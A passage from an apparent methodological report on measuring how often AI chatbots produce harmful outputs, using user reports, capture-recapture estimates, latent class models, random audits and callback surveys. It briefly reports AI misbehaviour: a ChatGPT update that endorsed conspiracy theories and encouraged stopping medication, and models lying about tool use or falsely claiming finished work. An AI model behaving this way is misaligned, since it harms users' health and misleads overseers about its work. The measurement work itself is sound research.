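Dismissed reports can correct for some changes in reporting. By the odds formula, the odds of harm change in proportion to r1/r0 if γ stays the same. Suppose the old version had 45,000 dismissed reports and the provider moves the report button to a menu, which halves both kinds of report. The ratio of confirmed to dismissed reports stays at 1/9, which correctly indicates that harm hasn't changed. If users instead notice only half as much of the harm as before, confirmed reports halve while dismissed reports stay at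 45,000. The ratio falls to 1/18, and the analyst again wrongly concludes that harm has halved.

Running both versions at the same time and randomly assigning users to them would rule out changes in the users, the report button or the news. It would not equalise e1, because the version affects how noticeable its errors are.

The provider can still draw a conclusion if it can put a limit on how much e1 has changed. If confirmed reports halve and e1 has risen or fallen by a factor of at most 1.5, the new harm rate is between 33% and 75% of the old one. Such a limit is easier to defend for a small update than for a model that attracts different users or makes different kinds of mistake. The rise in disempowerment potential among rated Claude conversations is also hard to interpret without a limit on the change in e1.

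### Trends in public incident records

Public databases make comparisons over time harder still, because media attention changes along with the technology. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to separate attention from risk with methods that health agencies use for incomplete disease data. For 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025, they fitted this model to the monthly counts:

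log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + c × attention + log(exposure)

Here t is time, and attention is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". Exposure is a rough measure of how many deepfake tools are in circulation, based on the popularity of eight open-source projects. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was imprecise and consistent with no effect (p = 0.121). Abraham and colleagues treated the incidents that the model did not predict as a signal of excess risk. This signal rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for 43 months.

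Reading the signal this way requires another exclusion restriction. At a given time and level of exposure, search volume must affect only whether incidents enter the database, not how many occur. But people may search for "deepfake" because they want to make one, or because deepfakes have become more common. The model would then subtract real harm along with the publicity. Search volume must also capture every change in reporting, since the model would attribute any other change, such as a newspaper hiring a reporter to cover AI, to risk. The rise in March 2022 remained after several changes to the model's settings, but none of those changes tests either requirement. The time terms also absorb any smooth growth in risk, so the signal can show only departures from the trend.

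Self-driving cars provide a rare check, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database correlated only weakly (0.12) with the number of reported collisions. Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", once with each source. The two sets of phases agreed barely more often than would be expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06).

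The clearest failure came in October 2023, when Cruise suspended its driverless cars. Its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, yet the database showed a small rise in incidents because media coverage had surged. Abraham and colleagues had not adjusted the self-driving data for attention, reasoning that spikes in media coverage are brief and don't systematically bias reporting. They conclude that a model of incident counts is not enough on its own and that experts should interpret its results.

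Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compare incidents with usage in the insurance report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Their incident index, which combines the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, grew 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025. Their usage index, which includes user numbers and business spending, grew 19-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, which they take as a sign, though not proof, that AI systems are becoming more reliable.

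The same figures would appear if the risk per use had stayed constant while the share of incidents recorded had fallen fivefold. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing in the AI Incident Database, as AI failures become too routine for journalists to cover. Company disclosures may be biased the other way, because companies that invest more in detection find more violations. The fall persisted in 44 of 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two data sources. This check can show whether a single source drives the result, but not whether reporting has declined in several sources at once.

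## Using users, moderators and classifiers as separate reporters

The methods so far treat reports as a single list, but a provider may have several. Users press a report button, moderators search conversations for problems, and a classifier scans traffic. If the provider records which of the three caught each harmful output, it can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many harmful outputs they all missed.

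### Estimating a total from two lists

Ecologists count fish this way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose users have reported 500 harmful outputs and moderators have found 400, with 100 outputs on both lists. Moderators therefore found 20% of the outputs that users reported. If they also found 20% of the rest, their 400 outputs are 20% of the total, which must be 2,000. With n₁ and n₂ outputs on the two lists and m on both, the estimated total is

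N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, and the general approach is called capture-recapture. It depends on two conditions. The first is independence, which means that moderators are equally likely to find a harmful output whether or not users reported it.

The second condition is that neither list contains false reports. If the users' list also held 4,500 harmless outputs, none of them on the moderators' list, the estimate would be 5,000 × 400/100 = 20,000. False reports multiply the estimate by one over the list's precision, the share of its entries that are correct. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, derives this rule for the case where the other list is complete and correct. An analyst can remove false reports by reviewing every entry. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025)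 explains how to adjust for a classifier's errors using a sample that people have checked.

### How severity breaks independence

Even two fully reviewed lists are dependent if severe harms are easier for everyone to notice. In the next table, users and moderators each catch 5% of mild harms and 80% of severe ones, and neither group influences the other.

| | Mild harms | Severe harms | All harms |
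|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| On each list | 90 | 160 | 250 |
| On both lists | 4.5 | 128 | 132.5 |
| Lincoln-Petersen estimate | 1,800 | 200 | 472 |

An analyst who ignores severity estimates 472 harmful outputs when there are 2,000. Both lists consist mostly of severe harms, so they overlap heavily, and each group appears to catch 53% of harmful outputs instead of the actual 12.5%. The usual 95% confidence interval, about 434 to 508, does not reveal the error.

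If reviewers record severity, the analyst can estimate mild and severe harms separately and get the right total. But the estimate for mild harms depends on an overlap of four or five outputs that both groups caught. An overlap of two would give 4,050, and an overlap of eight would give about 1,010. Separate estimates would also be too low if something else, such as language, made some mild harms easier for both groups to catch.

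When reporters specialise, the error goes the other way and the estimate is too high. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes a social network with two pipelines, an automated one for visual content and a human one for certain other labels. Suppose an AI service produces 1,000 harmful images and 1,000 harmful texts. A classifier catches 50% of the images and 2% of the texts, while users report 2% of the images and 50% of the texts. The classifier and the users each find 520 outputs, but only 20 are found by both, so the estimate is 13,520 when the true total is 2,000.

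An analyst who is confident that the same harms are easy for both reporters to catch can treat the estimate as a lower limit. In the severity example, the estimate of 472 is a valid lower limit and is higher than the 368 outputs the two lists contain between them.

### Reporters that influence each other

If moderators see only what users have flagged, everything on the moderators' list is also on the users' list. The overlap m then equals n₂, and the estimated total is n₁, the length of the users' list. If that list has 5,000 harmful outputs, the estimate is 5,000, no matter how many others go unreported.

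A classifier trained on user reports has a milder form of this problem. It learns to recognise the harms that users report and probably misses many that they don't, such as images made on request. A classifier that blocks outputs has the opposite problem. Users can't report outputs they never see, so the lists don't overlap and the formula divides by zero. The provider could let the classifier record its flags without blocking anything, but it would then knowingly show users some harmful outputs.

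Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much error shared failures can cause. The study replayed sessions of AI agents on a test system that kept a true count of their actions, which ranged from 316 to 353 per run. Two activity logs reached the analyst through relays that Theodoro shut down and restarted together, so the logs tended to lose the same records. The 95% confidence interval from these two logs contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average.

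Theodoro's main method pooled the two logs into one list and compared it with a record of the system's final state, which did not pass through the relays. The method's interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Another 23 runs failed integrity checks, mostly because of timing problems.

Independence can also fail without a visible sign. In separate simulations, Theodoro increased the loss of log records by a fifth for actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals that contained the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, while the intervals barely widened.

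### Three reporters and a latent class model

With three reporters, an analyst may be able to use a latent class model instead of having someone review the flags. The model assumes that every output belongs to one of several unobserved classes, here harmful and harmless. It also assumes that each reporter flags outputs in a given class with a fixed probability, and that the reporters' flags are independent within each class.

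Three reporters can produce eight patterns of flags, from none to all three. The shares of outputs with each pattern add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the harm rate π and, for each reporter, the chances of flagging a harmful output and a harmless one.

Having as many proportions as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but a theorem by Joseph Kruskal gives a condition that does. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, explain how it applies to latent class models. The solution is unique, apart from swapping the names of the classes, if the three reporters' ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, where r is the number of classes. With two classes, a reporter's rank is 2 if it is informative, meaning that it flags harmful and harmless outputs at different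 rates, and 1 if it is not. The ranks must then add up to 6, so all three reporters must be informative, and two reporters alone are never enough.

We can also write the solution as a formula. Let U, M and C equal 1 when users, moderators and the classifier flag an output, and 0 when they don't. Let cov(U,M) be the share of outputs that both users and moderators flag, minus the product of their separate shares. Let t be the average of (U − u)(M − m)(C − c), where u, m and c are now the shares of outputs that each reporter flags. Then

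(1 − 2π)² / [π(1 − π)] = t² / [cov(U,M) × cov(U,C) × cov(M,C)]

The analyst can calculate the right side of the formula from the flags. The left side has the same value for harm rates of 2% and 98%, so the names of the classes can be swapped. If a reporter is uninformative, two of the covariances are zero and the formula doesn't work.

To tell which class is the harmful one, the analyst needs to know that one reporter flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, though that reporter need not be accurate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the equivalent condition for a language model that judges the same item repeatedly. One small model in the paper met the condition because it accepted 88% of the items it should have accepted and about 79% of those it should have rejected. For harms that users like, a classifier would be a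 safer choice than user reports for identifying the harmful class.

### Two levels of severity

Differences in severity also violate this model's independence assumption, because reporters who all catch severe harms more easily are not independent within the harmful class. Splitting harm into mild and severe gives three classes, but the analyst must then estimate eleven unknowns (two class shares and nine flagging probabilities) from the same seven proportions.

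Suppose the 2,000 harmful outputs from the severity example are among a million outputs. A third reporter, like the other two, catches 5% of mild harms and 80% of severe ones, and nobody flags a harmless output. A two-class model would fit all seven proportions exactly but estimate only 221 harmful outputs. It would also imply that each reporter catches 77% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags about 79 harmless ones per million. The analyst would in effect be counting nearly all the mild harms as harmless and their flags as false alarms.

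Reviewing the flags would expose this mistake, but it wouldn't show how many mild harms the reporters missed. Even with no false alarms to estimate, two severity levels leave eight unknowns: the share of outputs at each level, and each of the three reporters' chance of catching a harm at each level.

Allman and colleagues recount Leo Goodman's finding that a three-class model with four reporters has infinitely many solutions, even though there are fifteen proportions and only fourteen unknowns. They prove that five yes-or-no reporters are enough for three classes, apart from exceptional values of the unknowns. The analyst still has to know the number of classes, and the five reporters must be independent within each class.

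### What an outsider can't see

A provider knows how many outputs nobody flagged because it knows its total traffic, but an outsider sees only the flagged ones. With three reporters, an outsider therefore has seven flagging patterns and six separate proportions, one too few for the two-class model. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that when the number of unflagged outputs is unknown, a latent class model is identifiable only if there are at least twice as many reporters as classes. An outsider therefore needs at least four reporters to separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, while a provider needs three.

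Independent public lists are hard to find. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both aggregate news reports, so a Lincoln-Petersen estimate from the two would mostly cover newsworthy harms.

The analyst also has to recognise when two lists contain the same event. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives a malware campaign one record however many victims it has, whereas another list might have an entry for each victim. Matching errors can be serious. In Theodoro's simulations on one set of agent tasks, matching records by what each action did produced intervals that contained the true count 40% of the time, compared with 95% for exact matching. Providers can avoid this problem by giving every output an identification number.

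### When the chance of detection varies between outputs

Severity rarely falls into just two levels, and an output's chance of detection could take any value. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models of this variation can predict essentially the same data from populations of very different sizes.

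Link gave an exact example in a later exchange with Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), published with their paper *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*. To apply it to AI outputs, suppose four reporters find 650 harmful outputs between them. Of these, 280 are caught by exactly one reporter, 180 by exactly two, 120 by exactly three, and 70 by all four. For any given output, the reporters act independently and have the same chance of catching it, but some outputs are easier to catch than others.

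| | Two kinds of output | A smooth range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each reporter catches an output | 25% for three-quarters of outputs, 75% for the rest | Follows a beta distribution, with many outputs close to 0% |
| Share of harmful outputs that somebody catches | 76% | 51% |
| Total harmful outputs | 853 | 1,280 |

Both models predict the same four counts. Assuming that every harm has some minimum chance of being detected doesn't solve the problem, as Link (2004) shows in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*. In an example with six attempts to catch each animal, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once. If 100 animals are caught, one model implies that 22 others were missed and another implies 15, although both predict identical data.

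Holzmann and colleagues prove that the total is identifiable if the analyst knows which family of distributions the detection probabilities follow. A beta distribution requires three reporters, and a model that divides outputs into up to m kinds requires 2m. Link accepts the proof but says that analysts usually choose a family for convenience and that the data can't show which family is right. Link recommends recording what causes the probabilities to vary instead, as reviewers would do by scoring severity.

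Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue more broadly that every capture-recapture estimate depends on an assumption about how the cases on the lists relate to those on none of them. Researchers can't test that assumption with the data, because the data contain nothing about the missing cases. Two models can fit the lists equally well and give totals arbitrarily far apart.

Their example is civilian deaths in the 1999 Kosovo war, using four lists that together contain 4,400 victims. They first assume that two of the lists, from refugee interviews by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, are independent, which gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths. The standard assumption for four lists, which concerns ratios of odds ratios and is hard to judge, gives 16,941. They prefer the first estimate because they can argue for its assumption from how the two organisations worked. They advise publishing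 no estimate where nobody can justify an assumption.

They also test how sensitive the first estimate is to dependence between the two lists. If victims on one list had 1.4 times the odds of being on the other, the estimate would rise to about 12,900. An AI provider could run the same test but would have to consider much stronger dependence, because in the severity example, harmful outputs that users reported had about 16 times the odds of being on the moderators' list as those that users did not report.

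### Language models as extra reporters

A provider could add reporters cheaply by asking several language models to classify each output, but the models may make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their answers carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

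Dividing the questions by difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the resulting loss of accuracy, so recording severity might not make such models independent either. More accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their errors are more correlated. If three classifiers all react to the word "bomb", a latent class model may identify the outputs that mention bombs rather than the harmful ones.

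Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out what can be learned about the harm rate if models' errors can depend on each other in any way. Without further information, the rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, because every pattern of flags might be equally common among harmful and harmless outputs. Assuming that harmful outputs get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't narrow the range, because both could still get equally many.

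Outside evidence of accuracy does narrow it. Suppose a classifier flags a share w of all outputs, catches at least a share a of harmful ones, and clears at least a share b of harmless ones. Then

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ π ≤ w/a

For example, if a classifier flags 3% of outputs, catches at least 60% of harmful ones and clears at least 98% of harmless ones, the harm rate is between 1% and 5%. The same formula applies to any rule for combining several models' flags. In an application to toxic text, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer found that recording which of three models flagged each text, instead of only counting the flags, roughly halved the width of the range.

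### Duplicate reports of the same output

Duplicate reports, which Liu and colleagues used for fallen trees, are another source of overlap. Their Theorem 1 shows how to estimate a reporting rate without knowing when a problem began. For each problem, the analyst counts the reports that follow the first one until the city inspects or fixes the problem, or until a fixed period ends. The analyst then divides the total count by the total time observed to estimate the rate, provided that reports arrive independently and at a constant average rate.

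Suppose people have reported 100 harmful AI images on a social network, and those images drew 130 further reports over a combined 650 days, or 0.2 reports per image per day. An image that stays online for ten days would draw two reports on average, and the chance that it draws none is e^(−2), or 13.5%. If every harmful image stays online for ten days, there are about 116 in total, including the 100 that people reported.

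This requires an output that many strangers see, such as a Grok image posted publicly on X or an AI summary that a search engine shows to everyone who asks the same question. A chatbot persona with thousands of users might also qualify, if the persona is the unit being counted.

Even among public outputs, audiences vary widely. If one viewer in 10,000 reports a harmful image, an image with 20,000 viewers has a 13.5% chance of drawing no report, while one with 100 viewers has a 99% chance. The platform can allow for this because it counts views, but severity is harder to account for. Liu and colleagues found that people in New York reported hazardous trees about 3.3 times as fast as illegal tree damage. The city records those categories, so analysts can estimate a separate rate for each. If nobody records what makes a harm easy to notice, duplicate reports come mainly from the outputs that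 people report most readily, and the analyst will underestimate how many harmful outputs go unreported.

Press coverage also produces duplicates. In October 2025, according to Abraham and colleagues, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, or more than four reports per incident. But the method assumes that reports are independent, and journalists read each other's work. If twenty newspapers copy one story about a chatbot, the database gains twenty duplicates, which are of little help in estimating the chance that a similar case would reach the first newspaper.

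## Random audits and randomised requests for reports

A provider can learn what its unreported conversations contain by drawing some of them at random and checking them. The draw takes no account of harm, so the harmful share of the checked conversations is a fair estimate of q, the harmful share of all unreported ones. Adding the confirmed reports gives the harm rate:

π = r1 + P(R = 0) × q

Suppose reviewers check 20,000 of the 9.95 million unreported conversations in the running example and find that 200 are harmful. Then q is 1%, and π is 0.05% + 99.5% × 1%, or about 1.05%. The 95% confidence interval for π runs from about 0.91% to 1.18%. From the reports alone, π could be anywhere from 0.05% to 99.55%.

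The provider can also use the audit to estimate how often people report harmful and harmless outputs. Dividing r1 by π gives an e1 of about 4.8%, and dividing r0 by 1 − π gives an e0 of about 0.45%, so γ is about 10.5. With enough checks, the provider can repeat the calculation for each type of harm and find out, for instance, whether γ is below 1 for images that users request.

This method needs no exclusion restriction, assumed curve or pure region, but reviewers must have a definition of the harm and be able to recognise it. Reports are therefore still useful for discovering harms that nobody has defined yet. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* gives the example of a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Users complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week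 later.

### How many outputs to check

To estimate a harm rate p to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, reviewers need to check about 384 × (1 − p)/p randomly chosen outputs. The 384 is 1.96² divided by 0.1². The table assumes two minutes per check and a working year of 1,800 hours.

| Harm rate | Outputs to check | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38,000 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 384,000 | 7 |
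| 0.076% | 505,000 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 3.8 million | 71 |

The third row uses the rate of severe reality distortion potential that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude conversations.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU AI Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI companies could publish the frequency of each kind of harm by analysing only a small sample of their traffic. A small sample is enough for common harms, such as wrong answers to legal questions. Rare harms need a sample that takes a lot of work to analyse, even though it is still a small share of the traffic.

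A decision may need more or less precision than this. The provider that would buy a safety filter if more than 1% of conversations were harmful can't be sure after 20,000 checks that the rate is above 1%, because its interval includes 1%. If the estimate stayed at 1.05%, the provider would need about 190,000 checks to rule out a rate of 1% or less. If the estimate had been 3%, a few thousand would have been plenty.

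If reviewers check n outputs and find none harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, because at any higher rate more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one harmful output. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI, in which a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case if the true rate is about 0.003%.

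### Using a classifier to choose what to check

Reviewers can estimate the rate of harm more precisely with the same number of checks by concentrating on conversations that a classifier scores as risky, as long as they also check some of the others and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For example, if a classifier gives high scores to 2% of the unreported conversations, reviewers could check a larger share of that 2% than of the rest.

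| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unreported conversations | 2% | 98% |
| Conversations checked | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Found harmful | 1,600 (40%) | 33 (0.2%) |
| Conversations that each check represents | 50 | 609 |

The weighted estimate of q is 2% × 40% + 98% × 0.2%, or about 1%. Without the weights, 1,633 harmful conversations out of 20,000 would give a rate of 8.2%. The margin of error is about 0.075 percentage points. An unstratified audit with 20,000 checks would have a margin of 0.14 points, and it would need about 68,000 checks to reach 0.075.

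Using a classifier score as a shadow variable required an untestable assumption about how users report. Here auditors use the score only to decide how many conversations to check, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Skipping low-scoring conversations would bias it, because about 20,000 of them are harmful in this example.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, runs a daily audit of this kind. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of *views* that go to content breaking a given policy. A post's chance of selection is roughly proportional to

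views^a × (risk score^b + ε)

The exponents a and b set how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring posts a chance of selection. Each selected post counts in inverse proportion to that chance. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk score multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11, depending on the policy. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's average rate.

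Dobi and colleagues also report that, across policies, these rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. This is some of the most direct evidence that reports, even after review, are a poor guide to the rate of harm. However, it comes from posts on a social platform, and private chatbot conversations may differ.

### When a model does the checking

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled posts, which cuts the cost per label by about 95%. But when harm is rare, even a very accurate model can flag more harmless items than harmful ones. Suppose a model checks a million conversations, of which 760 are harmful. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations and catches 90% of the harmful ones, it flags 999 harmless and 684 harmful conversations, or 1,683 in all. Counting every flagged conversation as harmful would give a rate of 0.168%, more than twice the true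 0.076%.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on medical screening, removes this error when the model's accuracy is known. If w is the share of outputs flagged, s the share of harmful outputs that the model catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

π = (w − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.168% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives the correct 0.076%. But the result is very sensitive to f. Assuming that f is 0.15% would give 0.02%, and assuming that it is 0.05% would give 0.13%.

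Estimating f requires outputs that people have checked. To estimate the harm rate to within a tenth of its value, people would have to check about 820,000 harmless conversations and count how many the model flags. Auditing the traffic directly would take 505,000 checks, so at this harm rate the correction saves no work.

It is more efficient to have people check the flagged conversations, and then a random sample of the unflagged ones to see what the model missed. In the example, they would find 684 harmful conversations among the 1,683 flagged. If they then checked 40,000 unflagged conversations and found 3 harmful ones, the estimated harm rate would be 0.076%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.09%. This would take fewer than 42,000 human checks.

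Dobi and colleagues treat the Rogan-Gladen correction as optional. Pinterest prefers to leave its main figure uncorrected and track s and f over time. If both stay constant, the uncorrected figure shows whether harm is rising or falling, but not by how much. If harmful conversations fell by half from 760 per million, the flagged share would fall by only 20%, from 0.168% to 0.134%, because the false alarms would remain.

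Human verdicts also vary. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians judging whether replies about mental health were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. An audit with a different panel of clinicians might therefore produce a noticeably different rate from the same conversations.

### Rates that AI companies have published

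OpenAI's post also contains some of the best-known prevalence figures for a chatbot. They describe ChatGPT's traffic in October 2025.

| Signs in users' conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages in the first column into numbers of people. With roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. In the second row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

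These figures depend on automated detection. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to allow some false positives to catch a useful share of the relevant conversations, and that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. It calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially.

More importantly, they count users in apparent distress, not harmful outputs, and ChatGPT may have answered most of those users well. For the replies, OpenAI published a relative improvement, estimating that a new version of its GPT-5 model reduced undesirable replies in these areas by 65% to 80% in recent traffic. The model also scored 91% on a test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. If the model did fail on 9% of the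 messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts, harmful replies to them would make up 0.0045% of all messages. The true figure could be well below that if ordinary conversations are easier.

Sheahan and Carroll come closer to estimating a rate of harmful output. For each of several models, OpenAI estimated how often replies in real traffic fell into 19 undesirable categories, including self-harm, fabricated facts and false claims of having completed work. The estimates came from at least roughly 200,000 conversations per model, which another model graded. In a sample of that size, a failure with a true rate of 0.001% would appear about twice, so estimates for the rarest categories are rough.

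Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential and publishes only relative figures. An outsider can learn that its audit detects a 6% change in a policy area, but not whether the rate in that area is 0.01% or 1%.

### Asking random users to report

A provider could prompt a random half of its users to report problems, instead of reading unreported conversations. As with a randomised report button, the exclusion restriction holds by design if the prompt appears only after the reply, because a prompt at the start of a conversation might change what people ask for.

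Let Z be 1 for users who see the prompt and 0 for the others. The reviewed reports give four equations:

r1(0) = π × e1(0)

r0(0) = (1 − π) × e0(0)

r1(1) = π × e1(1)

r0(1) = (1 − π) × e0(1)

They contain five unknowns: π and the four reporting probabilities. The assumption-free bounds apply to each half, so π must be at least the larger of the two r1 values and at most 1 minus the larger of the two r0 values. Every value of π between these bounds fits the data exactly.

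Suppose that without a prompt, users file confirmed reports on 0.05% of conversations and dismissed reports on 0.45%, as before, and that the prompt raises these to 0.3% and 4.7%. The harm rate is then between 0.3% and 95.3%. The prompt makes users six times as likely to report a harmful conversation, so the original e1 can't have been above one in six, and the lower limit on the harm rate rises sixfold.

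The range narrows only as more people respond. If a provider asked random users for permission to review a conversation and 60% agreed, the range would be 40 percentage points wide. If everyone agreed, the request would amount to a random audit.

### Why a constant odds ratio adds little when reports are rare

The constant odds ratio that Sun and colleagues describe would supply the missing equation. For AI reports, it means that the prompt may make everyone readier to report, but the odds ratio between harmful and harmless outputs stays the same. In terms of quantities the provider can observe, the odds ratio is

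[r1 / (π − r1)] × [(1 − π − r0) / r0]

Setting the odds ratio equal in the two halves gives an equation for π. But when few people report, r1 is much smaller than π, and r0 is much smaller than 1 − π. The odds ratio is then close to γ, which by the odds formula is r1/r0 divided by the odds of harm. Those odds are the same in both halves, so they cancel, and the equation requires little more than that r1/r0 be the same in both halves.

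The next table shows how little evidence remains. The figures without a prompt come from the running example, where reviewers confirm 10% of reports. The prompt doubles dismissed reports to 0.9% of conversations, and the odds ratio is constant.

| Harm rate π | Share of prompted reports that reviewers confirm |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.2% |
| 1.05% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 10.1% |

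An analyst would need about 180,000 reports from each half of the users to distinguish a harm rate of 1.05% from one of 2% by two standard errors. The assumption would also have to be almost exactly right. If the true rate were 1.05% and the prompt raised the odds ratio by 5%, reviewers would confirm 10% of the prompted reports, and the analyst would conclude that 10% of conversations were harmful.

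In Sun and colleagues' HIV survey, about 81% of adults had a known status. When responses are that common, the odds ratio differs substantially from the ratio of response probabilities, so the answer depends much more on the assumption.

### Asking the same people again

Survey organisations often contact people several times and record who answered at which attempt. These records, called callback data, show whether reluctant people differ from eager ones. Miao, Li and Sun (2021), in *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data*, show that with a yes-or-no outcome, two attempts give only four equations for five unknowns. They supply the missing constraint by assuming that, among people who haven't yet responded, the outcome has the same effect on the odds of responding at both attempts. Other influences on response may change between attempts.

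A provider could use this method when asking users for permission to review a conversation. Suppose it asks 100,000 random users about one conversation each, and 2,000 of the conversations are harmful. Each time it asks those who have not yet agreed, half of the users with harmless conversations agree, but only a fifth of those with harmful ones do.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
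| Agree at the first request | 400 | 49,000 | 0.8% |
| Agree at the second request | 320 | 24,500 | 1.3% |
| Never agree | 1,280 | 24,500 | 5.0% |

The provider sees the first two rows and knows that 25,780 people never agreed. Just under 1% of the conversations it can review are harmful. With this method, the provider uses the rise from 0.8% to 1.3% to calculate that 5% of the remaining conversations are harmful, which gives the correct overall rate of 2%.

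An older approach, the "continuum of resistance", assumes that people who never respond resemble those who respond late. Here it would put the harmful share at 1.3% for people who never respond and about 1.05% overall.

The callback method has passed one test against a known answer. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) analysed a postal survey about the 2020 US presidential election. Of the 3,892 people in the analysis, 1,312 responded to the first invitation, 495 responded later and 2,085 never responded. Turnout was 86.2% among respondents, but the official figure was 66.4%. The estimate was 80.6% assuming that responses were missing at random, 84.2% using the continuum of resistance and 66.5% using the callback method.

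Part of that accuracy may be luck, since the 95% interval ran from 54.8% to 78.1%. Other versions of the method gave estimates between 61% and 73%, all much closer to the truth than the raw figure.

The assumption about the two attempts can't be tested. Miao and colleagues consider it plausible when people stay silent because of a stigma that doesn't change, and when the attempts are close together. Someone who asked a chatbot for an illegal image would probably have the same reason to refuse both times, but someone upset by a harmful reply might refuse at first and agree a week later.

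That change could greatly affect the estimate. If a quarter of the remaining users with harmful conversations agreed at the second request, instead of a fifth, the estimated harm rate would be 5.5%. If only 15% agreed, it would be 1.0%. Li and colleagues found that moderate violations did not change their turnout estimates dramatically, but harm is much rarer than voting, so small changes in who responds have a larger relative effect.

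The method also needs a high response rate. When few people answer either request, the equal odds ratios again give almost no information about π. Callbacks therefore suit a survey of a few thousand users that the provider keeps contacting, rather than a report button that most people ignore.

### Who can carry out an audit

A random audit involves reading private conversations of people who never complained. A provider can limit the intrusion by removing names, letting a model do most of the reading or asking for permission. But asking for permission makes the sample selective again, because users with something to hide will tend to refuse. Nobody can audit models that people run on their own computers, a limit that Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their proposal.

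Outsiders can audit public outputs, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with Grok's images. Sheahan and Carroll tested a substitute for auditing private conversations. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their transcripts. The researchers had newer OpenAI models generate a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

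For three recent models, the rates predicted from WildChat were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all models and categories, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about eleven. Predictions were much worse for AI agent failures, such as lying about tool use, because WildChat contains few long tasks.

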